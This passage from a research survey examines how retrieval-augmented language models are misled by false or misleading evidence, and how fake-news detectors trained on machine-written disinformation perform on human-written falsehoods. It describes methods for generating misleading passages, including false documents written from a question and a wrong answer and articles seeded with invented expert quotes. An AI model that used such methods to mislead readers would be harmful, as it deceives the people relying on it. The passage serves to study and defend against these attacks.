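Half of the passages retrieved from the web took no clear stance or were not enough to settle the claim. This never happens in the two synthetic datasets that Hagström and colleagues used for comparison. In CounterFact, which software builds from Wikidata facts, the passage repeats the claim or states its correction. ConflictQA consists of the written passages of Xie and colleagues. The web passages were also longer, used more words that express uncertainty, and mentioned fewer of the names in the claim, so a reader had to work out how they related to it.

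Llama 3.1 8B disagreed with 97.41% of CounterFact's supporting passages, 71.16% of ConflictQA's refuting ones and 58.09% of DRUID's supporting ones. Hagström and colleagues call such conflicts rare in retrieved data, although the DRUID figure is more than half. The rate across all retrieved passages would be lower, since many take no side.

To measure how much a passage moves a model, they gave it a claim with and without the passage and recorded the probabilities of three replies: "True", "False" and "None". If a reply t has probability p without the passage and p′ with it, the change is

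Δ(t) = (p′ − p) / (1 − p) when p′ ≥ p, and (p′ − p) / p otherwise

The division expresses the change as a share of the largest possible change in that direction. The accumulated context usage (ACU) score is the average of the three changes, with the sign reversed for the two replies that the passage does not favour. Suppose a passage supports the claim, and the probability of "True" rises from 0.6 to 0.8, while "False" falls from 0.3 to 0.15 and "None" from 0.1 to 0.05. The changes are 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, so ACU is 0.5. A score of 1 means the passage moved the model as far as it could, and a negative score means the model moved away from the passage.

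On the synthetic sets, Llama 3.1 8B and the older Pythia 6.9B both followed supporting passages strongly, while refuting passages often produced negative scores. On DRUID, negative scores were rare and supporting passages had less effect. Results from synthetic passages therefore exaggerate both how much a model follows its evidence and how much it resists. No single property of a web passage, such as its length or its overlap with the claim, predicted the score well. The kind of site mattered more. Both models followed refuting passages more closely when the passages came from fact-checkers, perhaps because those articles are direct and discuss the exact claim.

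A model scores higher on ACU when it follows its evidence, and a passage from a conspiracy site counts the same as any other. DRUID therefore does not measure how often web pages mislead a reader.

Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, tried to measure that directly. Their benchmark is called RAGuard, like the unrelated retriever of Kumar and colleagues. It has 2,648 claims by American presidential candidates, about half of them true according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and 16,331 Reddit documents that a Google search returned for those claims. GPT-4 judged each claim using one document at a time. A document counted as supporting if the verdict was right and misleading if it was wrong, though GPT-4 could also call it unrelated. The labels were 16.4% supporting, 11.1% misleading and 72.5% unrelated.

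The table gives the percentage of claims that each model judged correctly. The middle column uses the top five documents from an ordinary retriever, and the last uses only documents labelled misleading. The prompts warned that documents might be unrelated or wrong.

| Model | No documents | Top five retrieved | Misleading documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 56.9 | 49.7 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5 | 61.4 | 36.8 |
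| Mistral 7B | 64.0 | 58.9 | 26.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1 | 57.6 | 30.6 |
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 65.9 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 68.6 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| o4-mini | 63.7 | 63.1 | 33.4 |

Every model did worse with ordinary retrieval than without it, though the loss ranged from half a point for o4-mini, which is within chance, to 12 points for DeepSeek R1. This result is more reliable than the last column, which is partly circular. Its documents were selected because they made GPT-4 answer wrongly, and models that resemble GPT-4 would probably fail on many of the same ones, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash reached similar labels when Zeng and colleagues had them repeat the exercise on a sample. The drop from the first column to the last also overstates the harm, because the first covers all the claims and the last covers only the 788 that have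 a misleading document, which are probably harder than average.

Web posts can mislead the model without containing a false sentence. In one example, the model treats a writer's doubts about a claim as a refutation. In another, it treats a post about the start of the COVID pandemic as contradicting a claim about 2010. Four people who judged 64 of the claims handled the same material better. The two with little political knowledge improved when they had documents, and the two experts stayed about level, though four people are too few to say much about human readers in general.

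### Whether readers favour machine-written text

If readers trust machine-written prose more than human prose, then training on machine-written falsehoods would prepare them for the harder case. Xie and colleagues' results can't show whether they do, because a model wrote both kinds of passage, which differ mainly in coherence. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) made a better comparison in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, giving models human-written and machine-written falsehoods on the same health questions.

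The questions come from TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems. Of these, 22 cover COVID treatments and 27 cover other remedies, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. Assessors had already marked real web pages as helpful or harmful according to whether they agreed with the medical consensus. Six methods from earlier work produced the machine-written documents. A model received one document with each question, and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether the answer took the correct side. A second model's judgments closely matched Gemini's.

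The table gives the percentage of correct answers to neutrally worded questions. It leaves out a paraphrasing method whose results were close to those for rewriting.

| Document | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | Llama 3 8B, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 81.6 | 81.6 | 86.3 |
| Helpful web page | 98.2 | 98.7 | 93.9 | 95.3 |
| Harmful web page | 37.7 | 43.4 | 38.3 | 70.3 |
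| Machine rewrite of a harmful page | 60.7 | 55.9 | 55.0 | 86.0 |
| Helpful page with its facts inverted | 34.5 | 37.1 | 27.9 | 78.8 |
| New text, modelled on harmful pages about other questions | 20.5 | 25.3 | 15.3 | 59.6 |
| New text, modelled on harmful pages about the same question | 6.1 | 6.5 | 2.2 | 39.9 |
| New text from the question and the wrong answer alone | 4.4 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 19.2 |

The rewrites were less misleading than the pages they came from in all four columns, by 12 to 23 points, which is evidence against a general preference for machine prose. The documents that a model wrote from only the question and the wrong answer were by far the most misleading. Amirshahi and colleagues attribute this to their freedom from an older text's wording, which makes them more fluent and confident. A simpler explanation is that such a document addresses exactly the question asked and commits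 to the wrong answer, while a harmful web page may cover other matters and only reach the point in its sixth paragraph. On this evidence, readers favour text that answers the question, and language models are good at writing it.

The general health set has 175 harmful pages and 229 rewrites, so some questions count for more in one row than in the other. The rewriting model may also have softened some claims. The printed margins of error, about 3 or 4 points, are too narrow because they seem to have been calculated as if every document were an independent trial, when all the documents concern the same 27 questions.

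Inverting the facts of a helpful page is the method closest to the training recipes. The inverted pages misled GPT-4.1 about as much as real harmful pages did on general health, and rather less on COVID. A trainer could therefore use this method to produce falsehoods about as misleading as real ones. They may still be the wrong kind of falsehood to train on, because two documents can mislead equally often for unrelated reasons.

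All the models resisted falsehoods about COVID better than falsehoods about home remedies such as duct tape for warts. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that this is because developers gave COVID more attention in training. Readers may therefore be least protected against obscure falsehoods, which are also the least likely to have a published correction. GPT-4.1 resisted falsehoods much better when the context also contained a helpful document, and the order of the two documents made little difference. Amirshahi and colleagues tested only GPT-4.1 on pairs of documents.

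### Where training passages and web text part ways

Someone who compares a swapped passage with a good source can identify the false word. Many of the posts in RAGuard may contain no false word, because they mislead by selection, by tone, or by applying a true statement to the wrong year. Zeng and colleagues criticise the counterfactual passages in RAAT for this reason. They argue that replacing the worldwide earnings of *Titanic* with another number would probably mislead a person too, so it tests little beyond whether the reader knows the figure. Learning to look for a name at odds with its surroundings doesn't help a reader with an accurate post about 2020 that a search returned for a claim about 2010. The reader has to compare dates, which none of the training recipes rewards directly.

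The answers also differ in form. The training questions mostly ask who, when or where, so the reader can copy a name or date from the passage. A question such as whether a vaccine prevents a disease has a yes-or-no answer that the reader can't copy, and the falsehood is a claim about cause and effect. A reader might learn to be wary of suspicious names and dates without getting any practice in weighing anecdotal evidence, such as a story about zinc.

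People also ask questions that assume an answer. Amirshahi and colleagues worded each health question to be neutral, to assume the correct answer or to assume the wrong one. With a harmful page about general health, GPT-4.1 was right 50.9% of the time when the question assumed the correct answer and 32.6% when it assumed the wrong one. Without a document, the scores were 92.5% and 66.7%. Natural Questions and TriviaQA mostly contain neutral questions, so they give a reader few, if any, training examples in which the page and the question contain the same mistake.

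The difference in tone between synthetic falsehoods and conflicting web evidence is the easiest to overlook, because test passages can have the same tone as the training data. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) set out to measure how readers cope with misinformation. She took 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions, and gave GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B three passages for each. The true passages came from Wikipedia. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the false ones, with instructions to contradict the correct answer subtly and confidently "in an academic / Wikipedia-like tone". The table gives the share of questions that each model answered correctly without passages but incorrectly with them.

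| Passages | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three true | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| Two true, one false | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| One true, two false | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three false | 56.8% | 56.3% |

GPT-4o had 74 such questions, so replacing all the true passages with false ones raised its errors from 28 to 42. Llama-3.1-8B's errors rose from about 20 to 27. These increases are modest compared with the errors that the true passages had already caused, and Yigit-Sert suggests that automatic retrieval left some of those passages noisy or incomplete.

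For her second measure, she graded the confidence of each wrong answer from 0 (hedged) to 2 (assertive). GPT-4o's average was 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with three true ones. Since the scale stops at 2, the wrong answers given with true passages must have averaged below 0.4, so at least 17 of the 28 were hedged. GPT-4o mostly became vague when the passages were true but unhelpful, and stated falsehoods when they were false. Neither the error rate nor exact match distinguishes these two kinds of error.

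The experiment would be too easy a test of learned skepticism, though, because a reader trained with RbFT might score well on it without being any better at handling a Reddit thread. The false passages contradict a known answer in encyclopedic prose, as RbFT's training passages do. Llama-3.1-8B also wrote the passages that it later read, and the Llama reader in RbFT had the same advantage. TruthfulQA lists wrong answers that people commonly believe, but the prompt gave the writer only the question and the correct answer, so some of the falsehoods are ones that hardly anybody believes, such as that a pen is more useful than a sword in a physical fight. Yigit-Sert lists the synthetic passages as a limitation and proposes using real search results next.

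Training also assumes that somebody knows the truth, because every example needs a target answer. PolitiFact rates claims on a six-step scale, and Zeng and colleagues left out the intermediate ratings because it is hard to say what would mislead someone about a half-true claim. In DRUID, the correct response to half of the retrieved passages is that they don't settle the matter. Even people find this hard to judge. Agreement among the crowdworkers was 0.71, where 1 is perfect, and only 0.50 for claims from the Northern Irish fact-checkers. RbFT and ATM always reward a definite answer, so a reader trained that way practises choosing between a true answer and a false one but gets no practice in leaving a question open.

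The amount of falsehood also differs. If RbFT uses its five replacement rates equally often, it replaces 60% of the passages in its training contexts. In RAGuard, a collection about politicians' contested claims, 11.1% of the documents are misleading, and an ordinary search returns at least one of them in the top five for 44.8% of claims. Most of the other documents are irrelevant. RbFT's noisy and irrelevant passages are therefore more realistic than its counterfactual ones, and an overly skeptical reader has many more chances to reject a sound passage.

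### Testing trained readers on real falsehoods

None of these six studies reports testing a reader trained on synthetic falsehoods on real misleading text. Nearly all of them used models as released, and they show how strongly false or contested text affects an ordinary reader, but not how much training would reduce that effect.

The closest thing to a test of learned skepticism is a trial by Zeng and colleagues of Corrective RAG, a method for coping with bad retrieval that uses a small trained model to score each document's relevance and runs a web search when the scores are low. With Llama 2 as the reader, accuracy on RAGuard fell from 50.57% without documents to 37.24% with the method. The web search ran in 70.1% of cases and mostly returned general sources such as Wikipedia, which were little help with politicians' claims. The result is a warning about methods that equate quality with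 relevance, since misleading posts are usually relevant. It is weak evidence about learned skepticism, because the scoring model was trained to score relevance rather than truth, and Llama 2's accuracy was already about chance without documents.

Zeng and colleagues recommend training on misleading evidence as future work. This report's recipes need an experiment that would take few resources. One could run an RbFT reader and an otherwise identical reader with only ordinary tuning on the harmful health pages, using each reader's answers without documents as a baseline. The health pages suit this test better than the misleading half of RAGuard because human assessors chose them without regard to how any model responded. Running the same two readers on the questions of Kortukov and colleagues would show whether the RbFT reader had also begun to reject true corrections.

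## Fake-news detectors trained on machine-written disinformation

Some researchers have trained fake-news detectors on machine-written falsehoods and tested them on false articles that people wrote, which is a version of the experiment missing for retrieval-augmented readers. A fake-news detector is a classifier that labels a single article true or false. Researchers use machine-written training data because human-written examples are scarce. Fact-checkers get through few articles, and publishers often delete false ones soon after posting them.

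### One false sentence in a true article

Huang and McKeown (2022), in *Faking Fake News for Real Fake News Detection*, read about 40 articles with false claims from websites with a poor record for accuracy. About a third of the articles used propaganda techniques, and more than 55% were accurate except for one or two claims. Earlier generators of fake news wrote articles that were false nearly throughout and used no propaganda, so Huang and McKeown built one that adds false claims to otherwise accurate articles and uses propaganda techniques.

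The method starts with genuine articles from outlets such as *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*. A summarisation model scores each sentence by how likely it is to belong in a summary, and the program deletes the highest-scoring one. BART, a language model that can fill gaps in a text, then writes a replacement that fits the words on both sides.

The replacement might only restate the deleted sentence, which would leave the article true. Huang and McKeown therefore use another model to estimate the probability that one sentence implies another. If y* is the deleted sentence and y′ a possible replacement, the replacement earns the reward

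r(y′) = −P(y* implies y′)

and BART trains partly on the loss

L = −[r(y′) − r(y″)] Σ log p(y′_t | y′_1, …, y′_(t−1), x)

Here x is the article with the gap, y′ is a replacement that BART samples at random, and y″ is the replacement it writes by always choosing the most likely next token. Suppose the deleted sentence implies y′ with a probability of 0.1 and y″ with a probability of 0.7. The rewards are −0.1 and −0.7, so the difference is 0.6 and training makes y′ more likely. If the probabilities were reversed, training would make y′ less likely. This term cut the share of replacements that the deleted sentence implied from 7.8% to 3.2%, and the program filters out those that remain.

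A replacement sentence can be true even if it does not follow from the original, so crowdworkers looked for evidence about each one. Huang and McKeown kept only the sentences that the workers judged inaccurate. Workers had to choose "inaccurate" if they found no supporting evidence, so a few true but poorly documented sentences may have been kept.

The program then adds propaganda to some of the false articles, using two techniques. For an appeal to authority, BART generates a made-up quotation from an expert listed in Wikidata or a person named in the article, introduced by words such as "confirmed that". Huang and McKeown noticed that a detector could spot all of these articles by those two words, so they made the program vary the verb and the word order. The other technique is loaded language, as when clashes between protesters and police in Cairo become "deadly clashes".

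The finished training set, PropaNews, has 2,256 articles, half of them genuine. Of the false ones, 30% contain an appeal to authority, 30% contain loaded language, and 40% contain the false sentence with neither technique.

### The gain on human-written disinformation

Huang and McKeown trained two detectors, RoBERTa and Grover, on PropaNews and on the output of three earlier generators that worked from the same genuine articles. They tested the detectors on human-written articles that the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes had judged. The PolitiFact set has 517 true and 369 false articles, and the Snopes set has 430 true and 280 false.

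The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance, as a percentage, that the detector scores a randomly chosen false article as more likely to be false than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50.

| Training set | PolitiFact, RoBERTa | PolitiFact, Grover | Snopes, RoBERTa | Snopes, Grover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover-Gen | 57.7 | 52.8 | 48.4 | 49.5 |
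| FactGen | 48.5 | 51.8 | 42.0 | 50.5 |
| FakeEvent | 46.3 | 50.3 | 45.4 | 47.4 |
| PropaNews, no human check | 60.4 | 55.2 | 51.5 | 52.4 |
| PropaNews | 65.3 | 60.4 | 53.0 | 54.1 |
| PropaNews without appeals to authority | 63.2 | 58.3 | 50.8 | 53.2 |
| PropaNews without loaded language | 64.7 | 56.9 | 51.9 | 51.7 |
| PropaNews without either | 61.8 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 50.9 |

Training on PropaNews beat the best rival training set in each column of the AUC table by 3.6 to 7.7 points, though the paper's abstract calls these F1 gains. The detectors were still weak. Given a random pair of one real and one false article, the best detector would pick out the false one about two times in three. On Snopes, both detectors were close to guessing even when trained on PropaNews. Scores also varied by 3 to 6 points between training runs.

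Huang and McKeown credit both propaganda techniques with improving detection. Their figures support this for Grover, which lost nearly all of its lead over the best rival without these techniques. RoBERTa, also trained without them, kept 4.2 points of its 7.7-point lead on PolitiFact and nearly all of its lead on Snopes. The human check added 1.5 to 5.2 points, so for RoBERTa it mattered more than the propaganda techniques did.

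Falsifying only one sentence doesn't help if the new sentence fits badly with the rest of the article. When the rival generators also replaced only the key sentence, RoBERTa's score on PolitiFact fell from 57.7 to 49.7 for Grover-Gen and from 48.5 to 41.2 for FactGen. Huang and McKeown attribute the drops to the fact that these generators write the sentence without using the text after the gap. A detector can learn to spot the resulting mismatch, as it can with entity substitution, but it won't find that mismatch in articles written by people.

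Huang and McKeown enlarged the unchecked synthetic set as much as tenfold, but RoBERTa stopped improving at five times the original size. It still performed clearly worse than a RoBERTa detector trained on human-written articles from Snopes.

### Who wrote it, or whether it is true

The true articles in PropaNews are entirely human-written and the false ones contain machine-written sentences, so a detector could lower its training loss by learning to recognise machine prose. That skill would be useless on the human-written test sets, so they make a good test. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) measured how much detectors rely on recognising machine prose.

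The researchers produced 4,084 fake celebrity stories by giving ChatGPT the headline and summary of a human-written fake article and having it write a new one. They trained detectors on these stories along with true and fake stories written by people. Then they had ChatGPT paraphrase true stories and checked whether the detectors still accepted them as true. These are the percentages of celebrity stories each detector labelled correctly.

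| Detector | True, by people | Fake, by people | Fake, by ChatGPT | True, paraphrased by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 80.9 | 78.0 | 99.9 | 24.2 |
| BERT-Large | 87.4 | 70.1 | 99.4 | 52.6 |
| DeBERTa-Large | 92.6 | 67.6 | 99.9 | 38.4 |

RoBERTa classified three in four of the true paraphrases as fake, though two of the paper's authors rated a sample and found the paraphrases about as authentic as the originals. The detectors had evidently learned to treat ChatGPT's prose as a sign of fake news, since every ChatGPT-written example in their training data was fake.

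Su and colleagues then added ChatGPT's paraphrases of true stories to the training set. The scores in the last column rose to 90.7, 89.5 and 94.1. All ten detectors they tested also caught more of the human-written fake celebrity stories, by 6 to 13 points. The table omits results for human-written true stories, so some of the gain on celebrity stories may have come from the detectors flagging more stories as fake in general.

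Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, seem to find the reverse, that machine-written falsehoods are harder to detect. They started with human-written false articles and had ChatGPT paraphrase them, rewrite them to be more convincing, or expand their opening sentences into a new story. Ten crowdworkers and several language models then judged whether each item was factual. The table gives the percentage they caught of the false items based on PolitiFact articles. GPT-4 was prompted to reason step by step.

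| Version | Crowdworkers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, by people | 40.7 | 62.6 |
| Paraphrased by ChatGPT | 38.4 | 56.0 |
| Rewritten to be more convincing | 24.2 | 53.6 |
| Expanded from the opening sentences | 21.4 | 41.6 |

Most results for other models and subjects go in the same direction, with exceptions. For example, GPT-4 caught 30.0% of paraphrased celebrity stories and 26.3% of the originals. Every item in the comparison was false, so the scores measure only how readily a judge calls something false, not whether it would flag true articles just as often.

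The two findings are compatible because Chen and Shu's judges had no training on labelled examples. They had not learned to associate ChatGPT's style with falsehood, and its calm, well-organised prose probably made it seem more credible. Su and colleagues' detectors had learned that association from thousands of examples. Machine-written falsehoods can therefore be the easiest kind for a trained detector to catch and among the hardest for an untrained one.

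### What machine-written misinformation looks like

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Lies*, compared human-written and machine-written misinformation. They reduced 250 human-written pieces of COVID-19 misinformation to short prompts that kept the story, its purpose and its evidence. GPT-3 then wrote a news item and a social media post from each. Its versions had 89% fewer informal expressions than the originals, 39% more emotional words and 52% more tentative ones. By the researchers' coding, 68% added detail, 30% added a conclusion and 13% admitted uncertainty or limits. The false passages printed for ATM also tended to include conclusions.

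Other traces depend on the generator and the subject. Su and colleagues found that ChatGPT's fake celebrity stories used less tentative language than human-written fakes, while GPT-3's COVID texts used more. A detector that has learned one generator's patterns could be misled by another's.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a detector trained on human-written COVID posts on both human-written and GPT-3 text. It caught 498 of 500 human-written pieces and 473 of 500 GPT-3 pieces. Of the 27 GPT-3 pieces it missed, 13 mixed in accurate statements and 21 named authorities such as the World Health Organization.

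Some of those misses may have been correct judgments. Posts were labeled "misinformation" because the prompt asked for it, but GPT-3 didn't always comply. One example post in Zhou and colleagues' paper mentions the belief that masks don't work and then recommends wearing one. Human checking raised scores for Huang and McKeown, perhaps because it removed items like this.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

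Newer results disagree about whether synthetic training data helps detectors recognize real falsehoods. *Synthetic News Generation for Fake News Classification* (2025) trained detectors on mixtures with different shares of synthetic news and tested them only on real-world news, both true and fake. A generator made the synthetic news by altering the facts of a coherent story. Performance fell for every model tested, and larger synthetic shares made it worse. The paper attributes this to patterns in the synthetic stories that differ from those in real misinformation.

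*Latent Reconstruction from Generated Data for Multimodal Misinformation Detection* (2025) reports the opposite for pictures with false captions. Detectors trained on captions that a model had falsified generalised better to a benchmark of 1,000 real examples than detectors trained on other datasets. One of those datasets has 847,693 false captions that a program made by swapping names, so the comparison resembles the one between rewriting and entity substitution.

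These results may be compatible, since the caption study compares one synthetic set with others and the news study compares synthetic data with human-written data. Huang and McKeown found both patterns in a single experiment, in which their synthetic articles were better training data than other synthetic articles but worse than human-written ones.

Detectors' accuracy also depends on the kind of falsehood. *Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026) tested recent detectors on 6,798 synthetic fake articles of a kind that people and language models could plausibly produce together. The best detectors scored close to the maximum on wholly invented stories but were unreliable on stories that mixed truth and falsehood, the most common kind in the sample that Huang and McKeown read. Because all the articles are synthetic, their style may also partly explain the high scores on invented stories.

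Some researchers deliberately use style to detect fake news. *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection* (2025) builds a detector on the traces that a prompt leaves in a model's writing. The detector beat the next-best method by 2 to 4 points of accuracy on fake news from three generators other than those used to make the usual datasets. It might help a platform find machine-written propaganda, but it has no obvious use against false articles written by people.

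### From one article to several passages

Hong and colleagues' discriminator and RbFT's labelling task both build a detector into the reader. In MacNoise and in RbFT's training data, language models wrote the false passages but not the true ones. The same imbalance led Su and colleagues' detectors to reject true paraphrases. A reader with this bias would discount a true page because a language model had written or polished it. Machine authorship can still be a warning sign. Su and colleagues cite a count in which machine-written articles rose by 342% on misinformation sites and 79.4% on mainstream news sites. But the rise on mainstream sites means that many such articles now come from ordinary publishers.

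Every wrong label counts as an error for a detector, but a reader that misjudges one passage may still answer correctly from another passage or its parametric knowledge. The mistake does the most harm when the rejected passage is the only source of the answer.

A detector also classifies the whole article, while a reader needs only the part that answers the question. If most false articles contain only one or two false claims, a reader that rejects every article with a false claim will discard a good deal of accurate information. An article can also be mostly true but wrong on the point the user asked about. Most of these readers use short passages, which reduces the problem because a hundred words contain fewer claims than a full article.

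A retrieval-augmented reader's main advantage over a detector is access to other evidence. Huang and McKeown attributed about 30% of the false articles their detector missed to a lack of background facts and 48% to a lack of recent news. The rest required comparing several documents. RoBERTa had learned from text published before 2019, and it caught 69.0% of false articles from before that year but only 51.9% of later ones. One missed article repeated a claim that the US immigration agency must fill 34,000 detention beds every day, when the law requires it only to have that many available. A reader whose retriever found the text of the law could correct the claim, even if the article's style gave little sign that it was false.

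Other errors would be harder for a reader to avoid. Another undetected article blamed Hillary Clinton for a flawed immigration policy and cited a Senate report that never mentions her. A search on the user's question might return the article without the report.

Training also gives detectors and readers different incentives. A detector has to label every article, so any cue that separates the labels helps it. A reader trained only on answers can ignore style on questions it can answer from memory. When it can't recall the answer and the passages disagree, it can go by how many passages support each answer, how plausible they sound, and their writing style. The incentive to rely on style is therefore strongest on the questions for which people most need retrieval.

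*Beyond Belief* is closer to reader training than a detector is, because it trains a model to reply to the user and includes no training questions about how far to trust a message. However, its 196 machine-written evaluation items came from the same generation run as its candidate training items, so a model could do well on them by recognising patterns in that generator's writing.

*Truth over Tricks* (2025) tests for such shortcuts by splitting a dataset so that the relationship between a superficial cue and the label differs between training and test. A similar test for readers could use authorship as the cue. Language models would write nearly all the false training passages, as they do now, but in the test they would paraphrase the true passages and people would write the false ones. A reader that judges passages by their claims should score about as well as before, while one that judges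 by style would favor the false passages and might do worse than with no passages at all.
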